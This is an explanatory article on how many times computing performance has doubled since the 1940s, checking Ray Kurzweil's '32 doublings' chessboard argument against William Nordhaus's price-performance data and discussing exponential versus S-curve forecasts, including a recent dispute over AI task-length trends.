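# How many times computing performance has doubled, and how many doublings may remain

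## Doublings, growth rates and measures of computing performance

Computing performance is the amount of calculation that a machine does in a given time, or for a given amount of money or energy. Writers often express its growth since the first programmable computers of the 1940s in doublings. At the end of the 1990s, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil estimated that it had doubled about thirty-two times, in a passage reproduced on the website book excerptise. Other counts are possible because the number depends on what is measured, which machine the count starts from and which later machines are compared with it.

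### Counting doublings and converting growth rates

If a quantity grows from P₀ to P₁, its doubling count is

n = log₂(P₁ / P₀)

which is the power of 2 that equals the ratio of the two values. Suppose that one machine does 5 operations per second and its successor does 40. The ratio is 8, or 2 × 2 × 2, so n is 3. The count need not be a whole number. A factor of ten, or order of magnitude, equals 3.32 doublings, a factor of a thousand just under 10 and a factor of a million just under 20. In the other direction, n doublings multiply the starting value by 2ⁿ, so thirty-two doublings amount to a factor of about 4.3 billion.

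Counting doublings makes errors in old, doubtful figures matter less. The economist William Nordhaus compiled performance data from hand calculation to the personal computer in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He warns that estimates for the earliest machines differ by as much as a factor of three, but an error of that size shifts the count by only 1.6 doublings.

If growth is steady, the doubling time T is the number of years divided by the number of doublings. It can also be calculated from the annual growth rate g, written as a fraction: T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. Something that grows by 10 percent a year doubles in 7.3 years, and something that grows by 41 percent a year doubles in two years.

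Economists often use a logarithmic growth rate instead of the ordinary compound rate. It is r = ln(P₁ / P₀) / t, where t is the number of years, and the doubling time is 0.693 / r. The two rates are nearly equal when growth is slow but differ substantially when it is fast, which matters for computers. As Nordhaus explains, a compound rate of 100 percent a year is a logarithmic rate of 69.3 percent. Logarithmic rates are convenient because a doubling and a halving over the same period have rates of the same size. A speed that doubles every year grows at 69.3 percent, and a price that halves every year falls at 69.3 percent, although its ordinary rate of decline is 50 percent.

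| Doubling time | Compound growth per year | Logarithmic growth per year | Doublings in ten years | Factor in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 300% | 139% | 20 | about 1 million |
| 1 year | 100% | 69% | 10 | 1,024 |
| 18 months | 59% | 46% | 6.7 | 102 |
| 2 years | 41% | 35% | 5 | 32 |
| 3 years | 26% | 23% | 3.3 | 10 |

Published growth rates are not always clearly identified as logarithmic or compound. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* reports that the number of transistors rose "34 percent per year", from 2,300 on the first logic chip in 1971 to 42 million on a Pentium 4 processor in 2000. That is growth by a factor of about 18,300, or 14.2 doublings in 29 years, so the 34 percent must be a logarithmic rate. The compound rate is 40 percent. A reader who took 34 percent as compound growth would calculate 11 million transistors for 2000, almost two doublings too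 few.

A compound rate can also be mistaken for a logarithmic one. Nordhaus describes all the growth rates in the study as logarithmic, but the 87 percent a year he reports for the world's fastest supercomputer between June 1993 and November 2006 is a compound rate. The speeds he gives for those dates differ by a factor of 4,700, which is 12.2 doublings. A logarithmic rate of 87 percent would imply nearly 17. Working from the first and last values is therefore safer than working from a quoted percentage.

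### What to measure, where to start and which machines to follow

The number of doublings can differ by several depending on which quantity is measured. Nordhaus found that between hand calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006, speed rose by a factor of 2.05 trillion, calculation per inflation-adjusted dollar by 7.1 trillion, and calculation per hour's wages by 73 trillion. These ratios equal 40.9, 42.7 and 46.1 doublings. The first and last differ by about five largely because wages rose, so an hour's pay bought more of everything, including computing.

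Computing speed has no single definition. Nordhaus's unit is the speed of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two such numbers in 80. He used addition and multiplication times for early machines and benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers time, for modern ones. He combined these measures into one index, and a direct test suggests that they are consistent. The index rated a personal computer at 410 billion times the speed of hand calculation, and a colleague who timed the same computer on simple sums got 470 billion, a difference of 0.2 doublings. The choice of modern benchmark makes more difference. Between 1992 and 2002, his index of performance per dollar grew at a logarithmic 62 percent a year, while a rival benchmark for personal computers, WorldBench, showed 52 percent, which over ten years amounts to 8.9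 doublings against 7.5.

A more basic difference between measures appeared in the mid-2000s. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) compared two kinds of score from SPEC, an industry-standard set of benchmarks based on real applications. A speed score measures how quickly a machine finishes one task, and a rate score measures how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Speed scores improved more slowly after about 2005, but rate scores kept improving at their earlier pace until about 2015. Manufacturers had begun to put several cores (separate processing units) on each chip. Four cores can finish four tasks at once without finishing any one of them sooner, so the number of doublings since 2005 depends on whether the user has one task or many.

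The choice of starting machine affects the number of doublings most in the early years, when a few years' difference meant a large jump in performance. In Nordhaus's data, the median machine of the 1940s was about 1,700 times as fast as hand calculation, and the median machine of the 1950s about 118,000 times as fast. A count that starts from the 1940s median therefore contains 6.1 more doublings than one that starts from the 1950s median. Kurzweil, in *Turing's Prophecy*, starts with the Zuse-3, which the German engineer Konrad Zuse built during the Second World War. Starting with hand calculation instead of the 1940s median adds nearly eleven doublings, but it also adds about a century of mostly slow progress, which lengthens the average doubling time.

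A count of doublings can follow the best machines or typical ones. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) includes only machines that outperformed every earlier one. This is practical because historical data are patchy and a series of records does not require information on every computer. Unlike typical performance, however, a series of records can never fall. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the median speed in Nordhaus's sample only doubled and median memory halved, probably because small personal computers had joined the large machines.

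The best computers can be far more powerful than typical ones. In November 2006 the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, was about 53,000 times as powerful as the top personal computer in Nordhaus's list, or 15.7 doublings ahead. A count that starts with an ordinary machine and ends with a supercomputer wrongly includes that gap as progress. Nordhaus also cautions that supercomputers are less versatile than personal computers and that their builders probably tuned them to the test used to rank them.

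### Transistors, chips and five measures of progress

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. In the type that most modern chips use, the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. The two states, on and off, represent the digits 1 and 0. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, whose output depends on its inputs according to a fixed rule. Logic gates combine into circuits that add, compare and store numbers. A common circuit for adding one pair of binary digits uses 28 transistors, so an adder for 32-digit binary numbers needs about 900.

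A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon on which a manufacturer makes many transistors and the wiring between them in one process. When transistors are smaller, more of them fit in the same area, and designers can use the extra ones for memory, wider arithmetic circuits or more cores. The first computers used relays and then vacuum tubes as switches instead of transistors, so computing performance could double several times before transistors came into use in the 1950s.

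Five quantities give the main long series of measurements:

- Price-performance is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys.
- Transistors per chip is a count of components, and its regular doubling bears the name Moore's law.
- Clock speed is the number of ticks per second of the internal clock that paces a processor; instructions per second equal clock speed divided by the ticks that each instruction takes.
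- Computation per unit of energy is the number of operations that a machine performs for each joule of electricity.
- Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training an AI model, and for the most advanced models it doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

These quantities influence one another but grow at different rates. A doubling of transistors has come with more than a doubling of performance at some times and less at others. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 computer performance grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law would indicate, which amounts to almost five additional doublings. Coyle and Hampton found that processor performance improved more slowly than Moore's law throughout the period from 1998 to 2023.

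### Exponential growth and the S-curve

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is then constant, and it appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. An S-curve begins in the same way and later levels off below a ceiling. Its usual form is the logistic curve,

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r the initial logarithmic growth rate and t₀ the date at which the quantity stands at half the ceiling. That date is also the inflection point, where yearly additions stop growing and begin to shrink.

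The table below shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially double every year. Two have ceilings, one at 1,000 and the other at 100,000.

| Year | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 60.2 | 64.0 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 255 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 804 | 3,935 | 4,096 |
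| 14 | 943 | 14,078 | 16,384 |

After six years the lowest curve is only 6 percent below the exponential, yet it has four doublings left, while the exponential has no limit. In general, the percentage by which an S-curve falls short of the matching exponential roughly equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. When the shortfall is 10 percent, the quantity is at about 10 percent of its ceiling and has 3.3 doublings left. If measurement errors are also about 10 percent, an analyst cannot detect the slowdown much before then. It may stay hidden for longer, since an analyst who does not know the true growth rate can fit a slightly lower one, which absorbs part of the gap.

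Errors in the data also tend to make estimates of the ceiling too low. The review *Forecasting* (2020) explains that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure permits, and that noisier data make this bias worse. It advises preferring the fit with the highest ceiling.

A recent dispute about AI illustrates this with real data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* the length of task that each model can complete half the time, measured by how long human experts take. METR found that an exponential with a doubling time of about seven months fitted these lengths well. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 of the same models and estimated that its inflection point had already passed, in June 2025. Their curve lay much closer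 to the data, but they had minimised errors in task length itself, whereas METR had minimised errors in its logarithm. The few newest and largest values therefore dominated their fit. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

METR replies that it has seen no slowdown, and that small differences early in an S-curve lead to very different ceilings. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the June 2025 inflection point first in a list of premature calls, because of the next model released after the analysis. The list also includes years of official forecasts that solar power's growth was about to level off. A separate reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four curve shapes, including one that levels off, fitted the data equally well but gave different forecasts.

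Growth may also be faster than exponential. Nagy and colleagues examined six long series on storage, data transmission and calculation, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could reject a constant doubling time in all six, and found that doubling times had shrunk. Several accelerating curves fit the past almost equally well but gave very different projections when extended by a few decades. One of them reaches infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible, so growth must eventually depart from that curve, however well it fits past data.

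A long exponential can also consist of several S-curves in succession. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the airspeed record as an example: propeller aircraft improved until they neared their limits, jets took over, and the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when no country wanted to pay for the next technology. Ge and colleagues prove a related result for technologies whose effects multiply. If each technology follows an S-curve and the inflection points are evenly spaced, the product grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate as the technologies level off one by one, and it flattens after the last. An observer cannot tell from the curve alone whether another technology is coming. An engineer who understood ramjets could have calculated their top speed in advance, and the comparable knowledge for computers is how small a switch can be and how much heat a chip can shed.

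## The claim of 32 doublings and the chessboard argument

Kurzweil gave his count of thirty-two doublings at least three times, in a 1995 speech, a 1999 book and a 2001 essay. Each time, he cited the story of a chessboard on which grains of rice double from square to square, and used his count to place computing at the board's midpoint. He argued from this that the most dramatic gains were about to begin.

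### Three versions of the count

In the speech, *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil put the number of doublings at "about 32", counting from the relay-based computers that Zuse in Germany and Alan Turing's group in Britain built in the early 1940s. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes. Four years later, *The age of spiritual machines* (2000), the paperback of the 1999 book, still gave "about thirty-two doublings of speed and capacity" since the first operating computers. The philosopher John Searle quoted this sentence in The New York Review of Books and did not dispute it. He was willing to assume that all of Kurzweil's predictions about computing power would come true, but objected that none of this would settle whether a computer is conscious. Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) put the number at "slightly more than 32".

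The count should have risen faster by Kurzweil's own growth rates. He gave a doubling time of 18 months in the speech and one year in the essay. At those rates, computing would have doubled four to six times from 1995 to 2001, bringing the total to between 36 and 38. The speech included a timetable in which computing reached the thirty-eighth square at the start of the new century. The chessboard passage is worded almost identically in all three texts, so he may have carried the number over.

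The essay contains enough data to check the count. Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 in constant dollars bought with 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. He found that this speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote the essay. From Zuse's machine of 1941, these rates give three doublings by 1950 and eight more by 1966. He did not say exactly when yearly doubling began, but elsewhere in the essay he associated it with the 1990s. The total by 2001 is 34 if doubling every two years lasted until 1990, and would be 46 if yearly doubling had begun right after 1966.

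He also fitted a formula to the same machines, in which C is calculations per second per $1,000 and y is the year:

C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table compares these methods, all starting from 1941. The last row uses an outside estimate from *The Progress of Computing*, a draft of Nordhaus's study, which put growth in computer power at close to 50 percent a year between 1940 and 2002.

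| Method | Doublings by 1995 | By 1999 | By 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's stated count | about 32 | about 32 | slightly more than 32 |
| 18 months throughout | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Period rates, yearly doubling from 1990 | 28 | 32 | 34 |
| Fitted formula | 31 | 34 | 36 |
| Growth of 50 percent a year | 32 | 34 | 35 |

Thirty-two was therefore a fair estimate for some point in the second half of the 1990s. By 2001 it was probably two to four doublings too low.

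The choice of first machine introduces a larger uncertainty. According to the speech, Turing's group replaced a relay machine called Robinson in 1943 with an electronic one, Colossus, which was 1,500 times as fast. That is 10.6 doublings in about three years, or a third of the count. Kurzweil described the jump as several of the early squares, but his timetable puts computing on only the sixth square at the start of the 1950s. Cost may explain part of the difference, because he preferred to measure speed per dollar and Colossus, with 2,000 vacuum tubes, presumably cost more than Robinson. But he did not say which measure he was using when he gave the count.

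### The rice story

The biographer Ibn Khallikan recorded a version of the chessboard story in 1256. In Kurzweil's version, the inventor of chess presents the game to the emperor of China, who offers him any reward he likes. The inventor asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The emperor agrees because the request sounds modest.

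Square k holds 2^(k−1) grains and the first k squares together hold 2^k − 1, so each square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined. The first 32 squares hold about 4.3 billion grains. At ten grains to the square inch, a field of about a tenth of a square mile would yield that many, which an emperor could supply. All 64 squares hold about 18.4 billion billion grains, which at the same density would need more than twice the surface of the Earth, oceans included. The second half of the board holds 2^32 times as much as the first. Versions of the story end with the emperor bankrupt or the inventor beheaded.

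The first square of the chessboard involves no doubling, so 32 doublings lead to the thirty-third square, the first of the second half. Kurzweil placed computing there in 1995, when he told his audience that people were "starting to take notice".

### From the chessboard to accelerating returns

Kurzweil argued that even experts tend to project the recent pace of growth forward, because an exponential curve is almost straight over a short period. He called this habit the "intuitive linear" view. Each doubling adds more than the one before, but nobody outside the field notices while the quantity is small. In his example, the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. The number of nodes doubled twice in each period, but only the later growth was conspicuous. He concluded that if computing has just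 completed 32 doublings, the conspicuous ones are still to come.

That conclusion requires the doubling to continue, and Kurzweil expected the chips of his day to reach their limits by about 2020. To carry the trend further he proposed what he called the law of accelerating returns: progress in any evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He put this into a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. The model assumes that

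V = aW and dW/dt = bV

with a and b constant. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil next let spending on computers, N, grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = bNV. With N = e^(ct), the solution is

W(t) = W₀ · exp[(ab/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, so doubling times keep shrinking. The essay prints a different solution, which simplifies to an exponential of t² and accelerates less, but the formula he fitted to the 49 machines is a double exponential.

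The important assumption is in the second equation, which has a given amount of computing always yield the same amount of new knowledge. Kurzweil called the first equation conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects, but he offered no evidence for the second. If discoveries instead become harder as knowledge accumulates, so that dW/dt is proportional to V raised to a power below 1, then with constant spending W grows only as a power of time and its doubling time lengthens. Steady doubling would then require spending to keep growing exponentially, which is a much less secure basis for a law.

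Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, but he argued from history that computing as a whole does not, because a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit. He identified five so far: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relay machines such as Robinson, vacuum-tube computers, machines built from separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth. He expected circuits built in three dimensions to be the sixth. In the 1999 book he promised that the next technology would take over "without missing a beat", a phrase that Searle quoted.

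Four successful transitions are a small sample from which to derive a law. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends can predict anything or merely connect arbitrarily chosen milestones. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a discussion of the 2005 book, similarly complains that Kurzweil picked favourable examples and left out the many technologies that broke the pattern.

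Even for computing, the early record is less smooth than Kurzweil suggested. He said in 1995 that doubling every 18 months had held for more than a hundred years. That pace would have produced 33 doublings between 1890 and 1940. Nordhaus found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War, and his draft estimates an improvement of perhaps tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, over the whole century before it. Kurzweil's 2001 essay had already changed the doubling time for that period from 18 months to three years.

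### Brynjolfsson and McAfee's date of 2006

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the chessboard argument in their book *Race Against the Machine* and arrived at a different date. A slide from McAfee's lecture *The Second Machine Age* gives their calculation as 1958 + 32 × 1.5 = 2006. They started from 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, began to track information technology, and they took 1.5 years as the doubling period for Moore's law. By this calculation, the economy entered the second half of the board in 2006, although McAfee put a question mark after the statement.

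The calculation starts from a decision by a statistical agency and assumes a doubling time. It uses no measurements of computers. Other reasonable starting points and doubling times move the result by decades, as the next table shows.

| Start of the count | 32 doublings at 12 months | At 18 months | At 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941, Zuse's relay computer | 1973 | 1989 | 2005 |
| 1958, US statistics on information technology | 1990 | 2006 | 2022 |
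| 1971, first commercial single-chip processor | 2003 | 2019 | 2035 |

*The Economist* put the argument most forcefully, in a passage that the blog Conversable Economist reproduces. The magazine says that on the second half of the board, each new round of innovation delivers a jolt "as powerful as all previous rounds combined". This is true of doubling, but it applies equally to the first half, where the third square holds four grains and the two before it hold three in total, so a computer engineer in 1950 could have said the same about the latest machine.

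### Why nothing happens at square 32

An exponential curve has no special point. If a quantity doubles in every period T, then

P(t + s) = 2^(s/T) × P(t)

so moving along the curve by a time s has the same effect as changing the units on the vertical axis. Any apparent bend comes from the way the chart is drawn. On a chart with an ordinary scale, the last five doublings take up 97 percent of the height and everything earlier lies close to the bottom. With a doubling time of 18 months, a chart that ends in 1975 seems to take off in the late 1960s, and a chart that ends in 2025 seems to take off around 2017.

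The investor Steve Jurvetson made this point about Kurzweil's 2005 book in a comment preserved in the blog post *singularity is near* (2005). He wrote that if you redraw the chart five years later, the bend will have moved forward by five years. Kevin Kelly developed the objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a coming rupture in human history. Kelly argued that if the singularity is the near-vertical end of an exponential chart, it is near at every date, past and future.

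The dates in this debate have moved much as Jurvetson predicted. Kurzweil put the midpoint of the board in 1995, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee put it in 2006. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" began in the early 2020s.

The objection applies only partly to the double exponential in the 2001 essay. Its doubling time shrinks, so an observer could tell two points on the curve apart without knowing the units. But nothing about the curve singles out the thirty-second doubling. Its logarithm is, apart from a constant, an ordinary exponential, which has no distinct point where it bends.

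The chessboard's 64 squares are also no reason to expect 64 doublings in computing, where the limit depends on physics and money. After 32 doublings, the process would be nearly over if the limit were 40, but only about a third of the way through if it were 100. In the story, the emperor's fixed supply of rice runs out long before the last square. Taken literally, the story describes a doubling that has to stop, so it fits badly with an argument that computing will keep going.

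### Fixed thresholds

In his 2006 reply to Kelly, *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil accepted that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but still defended the argument. He noted that when the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the network grew from 10 million to 80 million about ten years later, the curve had the same shape, but the consequences were far greater.

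This is the best defence of the chessboard argument. A curve may have no natural scale, but the people who live with the technology do. There is a fixed number of them, they speak at a certain speed, and their brains do a certain amount of processing. If some use of computers becomes possible at a performance K, and current performance is P, the number of doublings still to come is

n = log₂(K / P)

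A turning point can then exist, and its position depends on K. The number of doublings since the 1940s does not enter the equation.

Kurzweil's own forecasts have this form. He estimated the capacity of the human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. His formula gives about 4.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2001, which is 22 doublings short of the brain. At one doubling a year, the two would match in 2023, the date he gave. He noted that even large errors in the brain estimate would shift the date by only a few years, which is correct as long as growth continues. His reply to Kelly gives a range from 10^14 to 10^16, a difference of 6.6 doublings. Brain capacity may not be the right threshold, however, since he wrote in the essay that hardware of this capacity is necessary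 but not sufficient for human-level intelligence.

Thresholds also weaken the claim that the first half of the board was uneventful. By the timetable in the speech, the 1950s and 1960s cover the sixth to the eighteenth square. In those years programs proved theorems in logic, solved algebra problems stated in English and played respectable tournament chess. The machines that broke German codes, which affected the whole war, belong to the first squares. Yet in 1995 computers still could not do some things that a small child can, such as telling a dog from a cat. Useful thresholds are evidently scattered across the board, and finding each one requires looking at the task concerned.

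The Internet example also suggests a limit that Kurzweil did not discuss. Growth from 80 million nodes to one for every person alive takes fewer than seven doublings. In cases like this, where later doublings matter because they are large relative to the population, the population's size may also stop the growth.

The chessboard argument is still in use. The essay *The second half of the chessboard* applies it to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, with a doubling time of seven months, and asks managers how many doublings their firms can survive. This is a sensible question about thresholds, but its answer does not depend on the chessboard analogy.

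### The forecasts of 1995 and 2001

In the 1995 speech, Kurzweil predicted 18 more doublings over the next three decades. He expected ten to come from stacking circuits in cubes a thousand layers deep, since 2^10 is 1,024, and the other eight from narrowing the lines on a chip to 40 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Eight doublings of density mean 256 times as many components per unit of area, which requires lines one-sixteenth as wide, so the lines he started from were about 640 nanometres wide.

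The narrower lines arrived early. Conversable Economist quotes a report that Intel was manufacturing with 22-nanometre features by October 2012, although by then such figures were more names for generations of technology than measured widths. Thousand-layer processors did not appear. Kurzweil had expected superconducting circuits, which give off no heat, to make the cubes possible from the late 1990s. Without them, heat from the inner layers is difficult to remove. Thirty years later, processors still had one layer of transistors or a small stack of chips. Flash memory, which only stores data, had reached a few hundred layers.

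The total was nevertheless higher than Kurzweil had predicted, at about 22 doublings instead of 18. He reports in the 2024 book that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is 13.5 doublings, and his formula gives about eight more for the decade before. This somewhat supports his general view that engineers find another method when one stops working, but it also suggests that he could not predict which method they would use.

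His forecast for Moore's law was too cautious. In the essay he wrote that it would die "no later than the year 2019", when the features of transistors would be only a few atoms wide. In 2024 he still described the physical limits of transistors as lying ahead. Some engineers would say that Moore's law had slowed or ended well before 2019, depending on how they define it, but shrinking did not stop as he described. The shift to a sixth technology, which he had expected in the 2010s, has therefore not happened yet, and his claim that it will happen without a pause remains untested.

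Kurzweil's forecast for brain-scale computing was too optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. In a 2024 conversation that the venture capital firm Bessemer published as *AI escape velocity*, he said the best machine on his chart delivered 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. That is short of the forecast by a factor of about 150, or seven doublings. Inflation since 2001 accounts for a little under one of those doublings.

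The shortfall is larger than it looks because Kurzweil changed which calculations he counted. For 2000 and later, he counted the simple ones that neural networks use, which he estimated to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. A factor of 100 adds 6.6 doublings to the forecast without any improvement in hardware.

### The count since 1939

Kurzweil gave a much higher figure in 2024. In a recorded TED talk, *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, he said that a constant dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and half a trillion on a recent Nvidia chip, a 75-quadrillion-fold increase by his count. That equals 56 doublings in 85 years.

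In the conversation with Bessemer, he gave a lower figure of 20 quadrillion. That series ended with a Google computer at 130 billion calculations per second, which makes 54 doublings. The newer Nvidia chip accounts for the other two. In an interview for Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he combined the larger total with an end value of 135 billion, but that end value would give only about 19 quadrillion. The chart in *The Singularity is Nearer* stops in 2023, so it corresponds to the lower figure. The book also gives gains over several shorter periods.

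| Period | Gain in computing per constant dollar | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–2024 | 75 quadrillion | 56 | 18 months |
| 1939–2023 | 20 quadrillion | 54 | 19 months |
| 1959–2023 | 1.6 trillion | 41 | 19 months |
| 1969–2016 | 2.8 billion | 31 | 18 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200 | 13.5 | 16 months |

These figures contradict the acceleration that Kurzweil reported in 2001. He wrote then that the 49 machines did not form a straight line on a logarithmic chart and that the rate of growth was itself growing exponentially. His formula gives nearly 18 doublings between 2005 and 2023, with a doubling time of 11 months by the end of that period. He has since reported 13.5 doublings and a doubling time of 16 months. In the 2024 interviews he described the same kind of chart as an absolutely straight line, with equal progress every year for eighty years. The 18-month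 rule of the 1995 speech fits his later data better than the double exponential that replaced it, at least for the period since 1939.

Computing performance doubled almost 32 times between 1969 and 2016, so a count starting with the computers of the late 1960s would have reached the middle of the chessboard around 2017. A count starting in 1939 was on the 57th square, the first in the last row, in 2024. If performance doubled every 16 months, that count would reach the 64th square in about 2033, seven years before the date given in the 1995 speech.

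## Computing per dollar since the 1940s

Nordhaus's tables allow a second count of the thirty-two doublings in price-performance, using data that Kurzweil did not select. Nordhaus's and Kurzweil's totals agree closely up to 2005. Later estimates diverge, mainly because analysts switched from ordinary processors to graphics and AI chips and stopped counting the same operations.

### How Nordhaus built his series

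The series covers 253 devices for which Nordhaus found basic data on price and performance. No single test suits all of them, because an adding machine cannot play chess and addition speed is a poor measure of a modern computer's performance. He therefore linked several tests in sequence.

For machines before about 1944, he used addition time and treated multiplication as repeated addition, since virtually every commercial machine could only add. For computers up to about 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the research organisation RAND. Knight's rating rises with a machine's memory and the length of the numbers it handles, and falls with the time it needs for calculation, input and output. Later machines have scores in instructions per second and, from 1993, in SPEC points. The 2000 version of SPEC timed 26 programs, including a chess player, a word processor and a crash simulation.

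Another formula, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, needs only data that exist for nearly every computer since 1940 and for many calculators:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator estimates how much information one instruction processes. The denominator is the average time per operation in a program that adds seven times as often as it multiplies. Doubling the memory adds only 1 to the numerator, whereas doubling the speed of arithmetic doubles the result.

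To find the cost of a calculation, Nordhaus counted 10 percent of each machine's price a year as interest and 10 percent as depreciation, assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs. A $1,000 computer thus costs ten cents an hour before operating costs. These assumptions are rough, but an error of 20 percent changes the count by only a quarter of a doubling. The tests probably introduce a larger bias, because each includes only tasks that computers of its day could do. If Nordhaus could have priced modern tasks on the machines of 1950, he would have found a steeper fall in cost.

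### The break of 1944 and the decades after it

Mechanical calculators were only modestly faster than people. In a test that the manufacturer Burroughs published in 1909, a clerk with an adding machine took a minute and a half to do work that took nine minutes by hand. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion from the postal ministry added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120. Nordhaus estimated that the best machines before the Second World War were 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation. In his regression on 235 devices, the cost per calculation fell by only 0.6 percent a year before 1945, and that estimate is smaller than its standard error.

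A statistical test placed the break in the trend in 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. From 1945, the regression lets the growth rate change every ten years. The table converts these logarithmic rates into doublings of price-performance.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Doubling time | Doublings | Total since 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 18 months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
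| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months | 6.1 | 12.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 23 months | 5.2 | 17.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 39 months | 3.1 | 21.0 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months | 10.7 | 31.7 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months | 9.6 | 41.4 |

Half of the doublings up to 2006 came after 1985. Nordhaus could not establish exactly when the slow period before 1985 began or what caused it. Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, and the changes at 1955, 1965 and 1995 could be noise. The total number of doublings is more reliable than its division into decades. Nordhaus also gives two broader growth rates, 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent a year afterwards, which produce 32.5 doublings by 1995, within one doubling of the total in the table.

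### Which versions of "32" hold

Price-performance had therefore doubled 31.7 times by 1995, when Kurzweil told his audience "about 32". His figure was as accurate as the data allow for that measure and that date. The count had reached about 35 by the time of the 1999 book and 37 by the 2001 essay, so his figure was too low by then.

In the book, however, Kurzweil wrote of doublings "of speed and capacity", which are different quantities. Nordhaus gives the median machine's value on several measures for each period, and the next table counts doublings from the 1940s median.

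| Measure | To the 1990s | To 2000–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 24.5 | 28.9 |
| Fast memory | 17.1 | 22.1 |
| Speed per inflation-adjusted dollar | 30.2 | 37.4 |
| Speed per hour's wages | 31.0 | 38.5 |

Even by 2006, the speed and memory of a typical computer had each doubled fewer than 32 times. Performance per dollar rose more than speed because computers also became cheaper. The median machine of the 1990s was about 24 million times as fast as that of the 1940s and cost roughly a fiftieth as much per hour, after adjusting for inflation.

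The fastest computers have passed 32 doublings of speed. The leading supercomputer of June 1993 performed 59.7 billion floating-point operations per second, which is 34 doublings above the median machine of the 1940s by Nordhaus's rough conversion. This compares a record machine with a median one, so record speeds had doubled somewhat fewer than 34 times by then.

Other data sets broadly support the count for price-performance. The research project AI Impacts collected several in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years, or about 30 doublings between 1945 and 1995. For floating-point operations, the tenfold gain took 7.7 years, or 22 doublings over the same period. At that slower rate, the 32nd doubling would have come in 2019.

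These sources are not fully independent. AI Impacts notes that Nordhaus's draft took much of its data from Moravec, as did a series by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber. Sandberg and Bostrom used prices that John McCallum had collected, as did Nordhaus for later machines. An error in Moravec's or McCallum's data would therefore affect several of the published estimates.

### One smooth curve or separate periods

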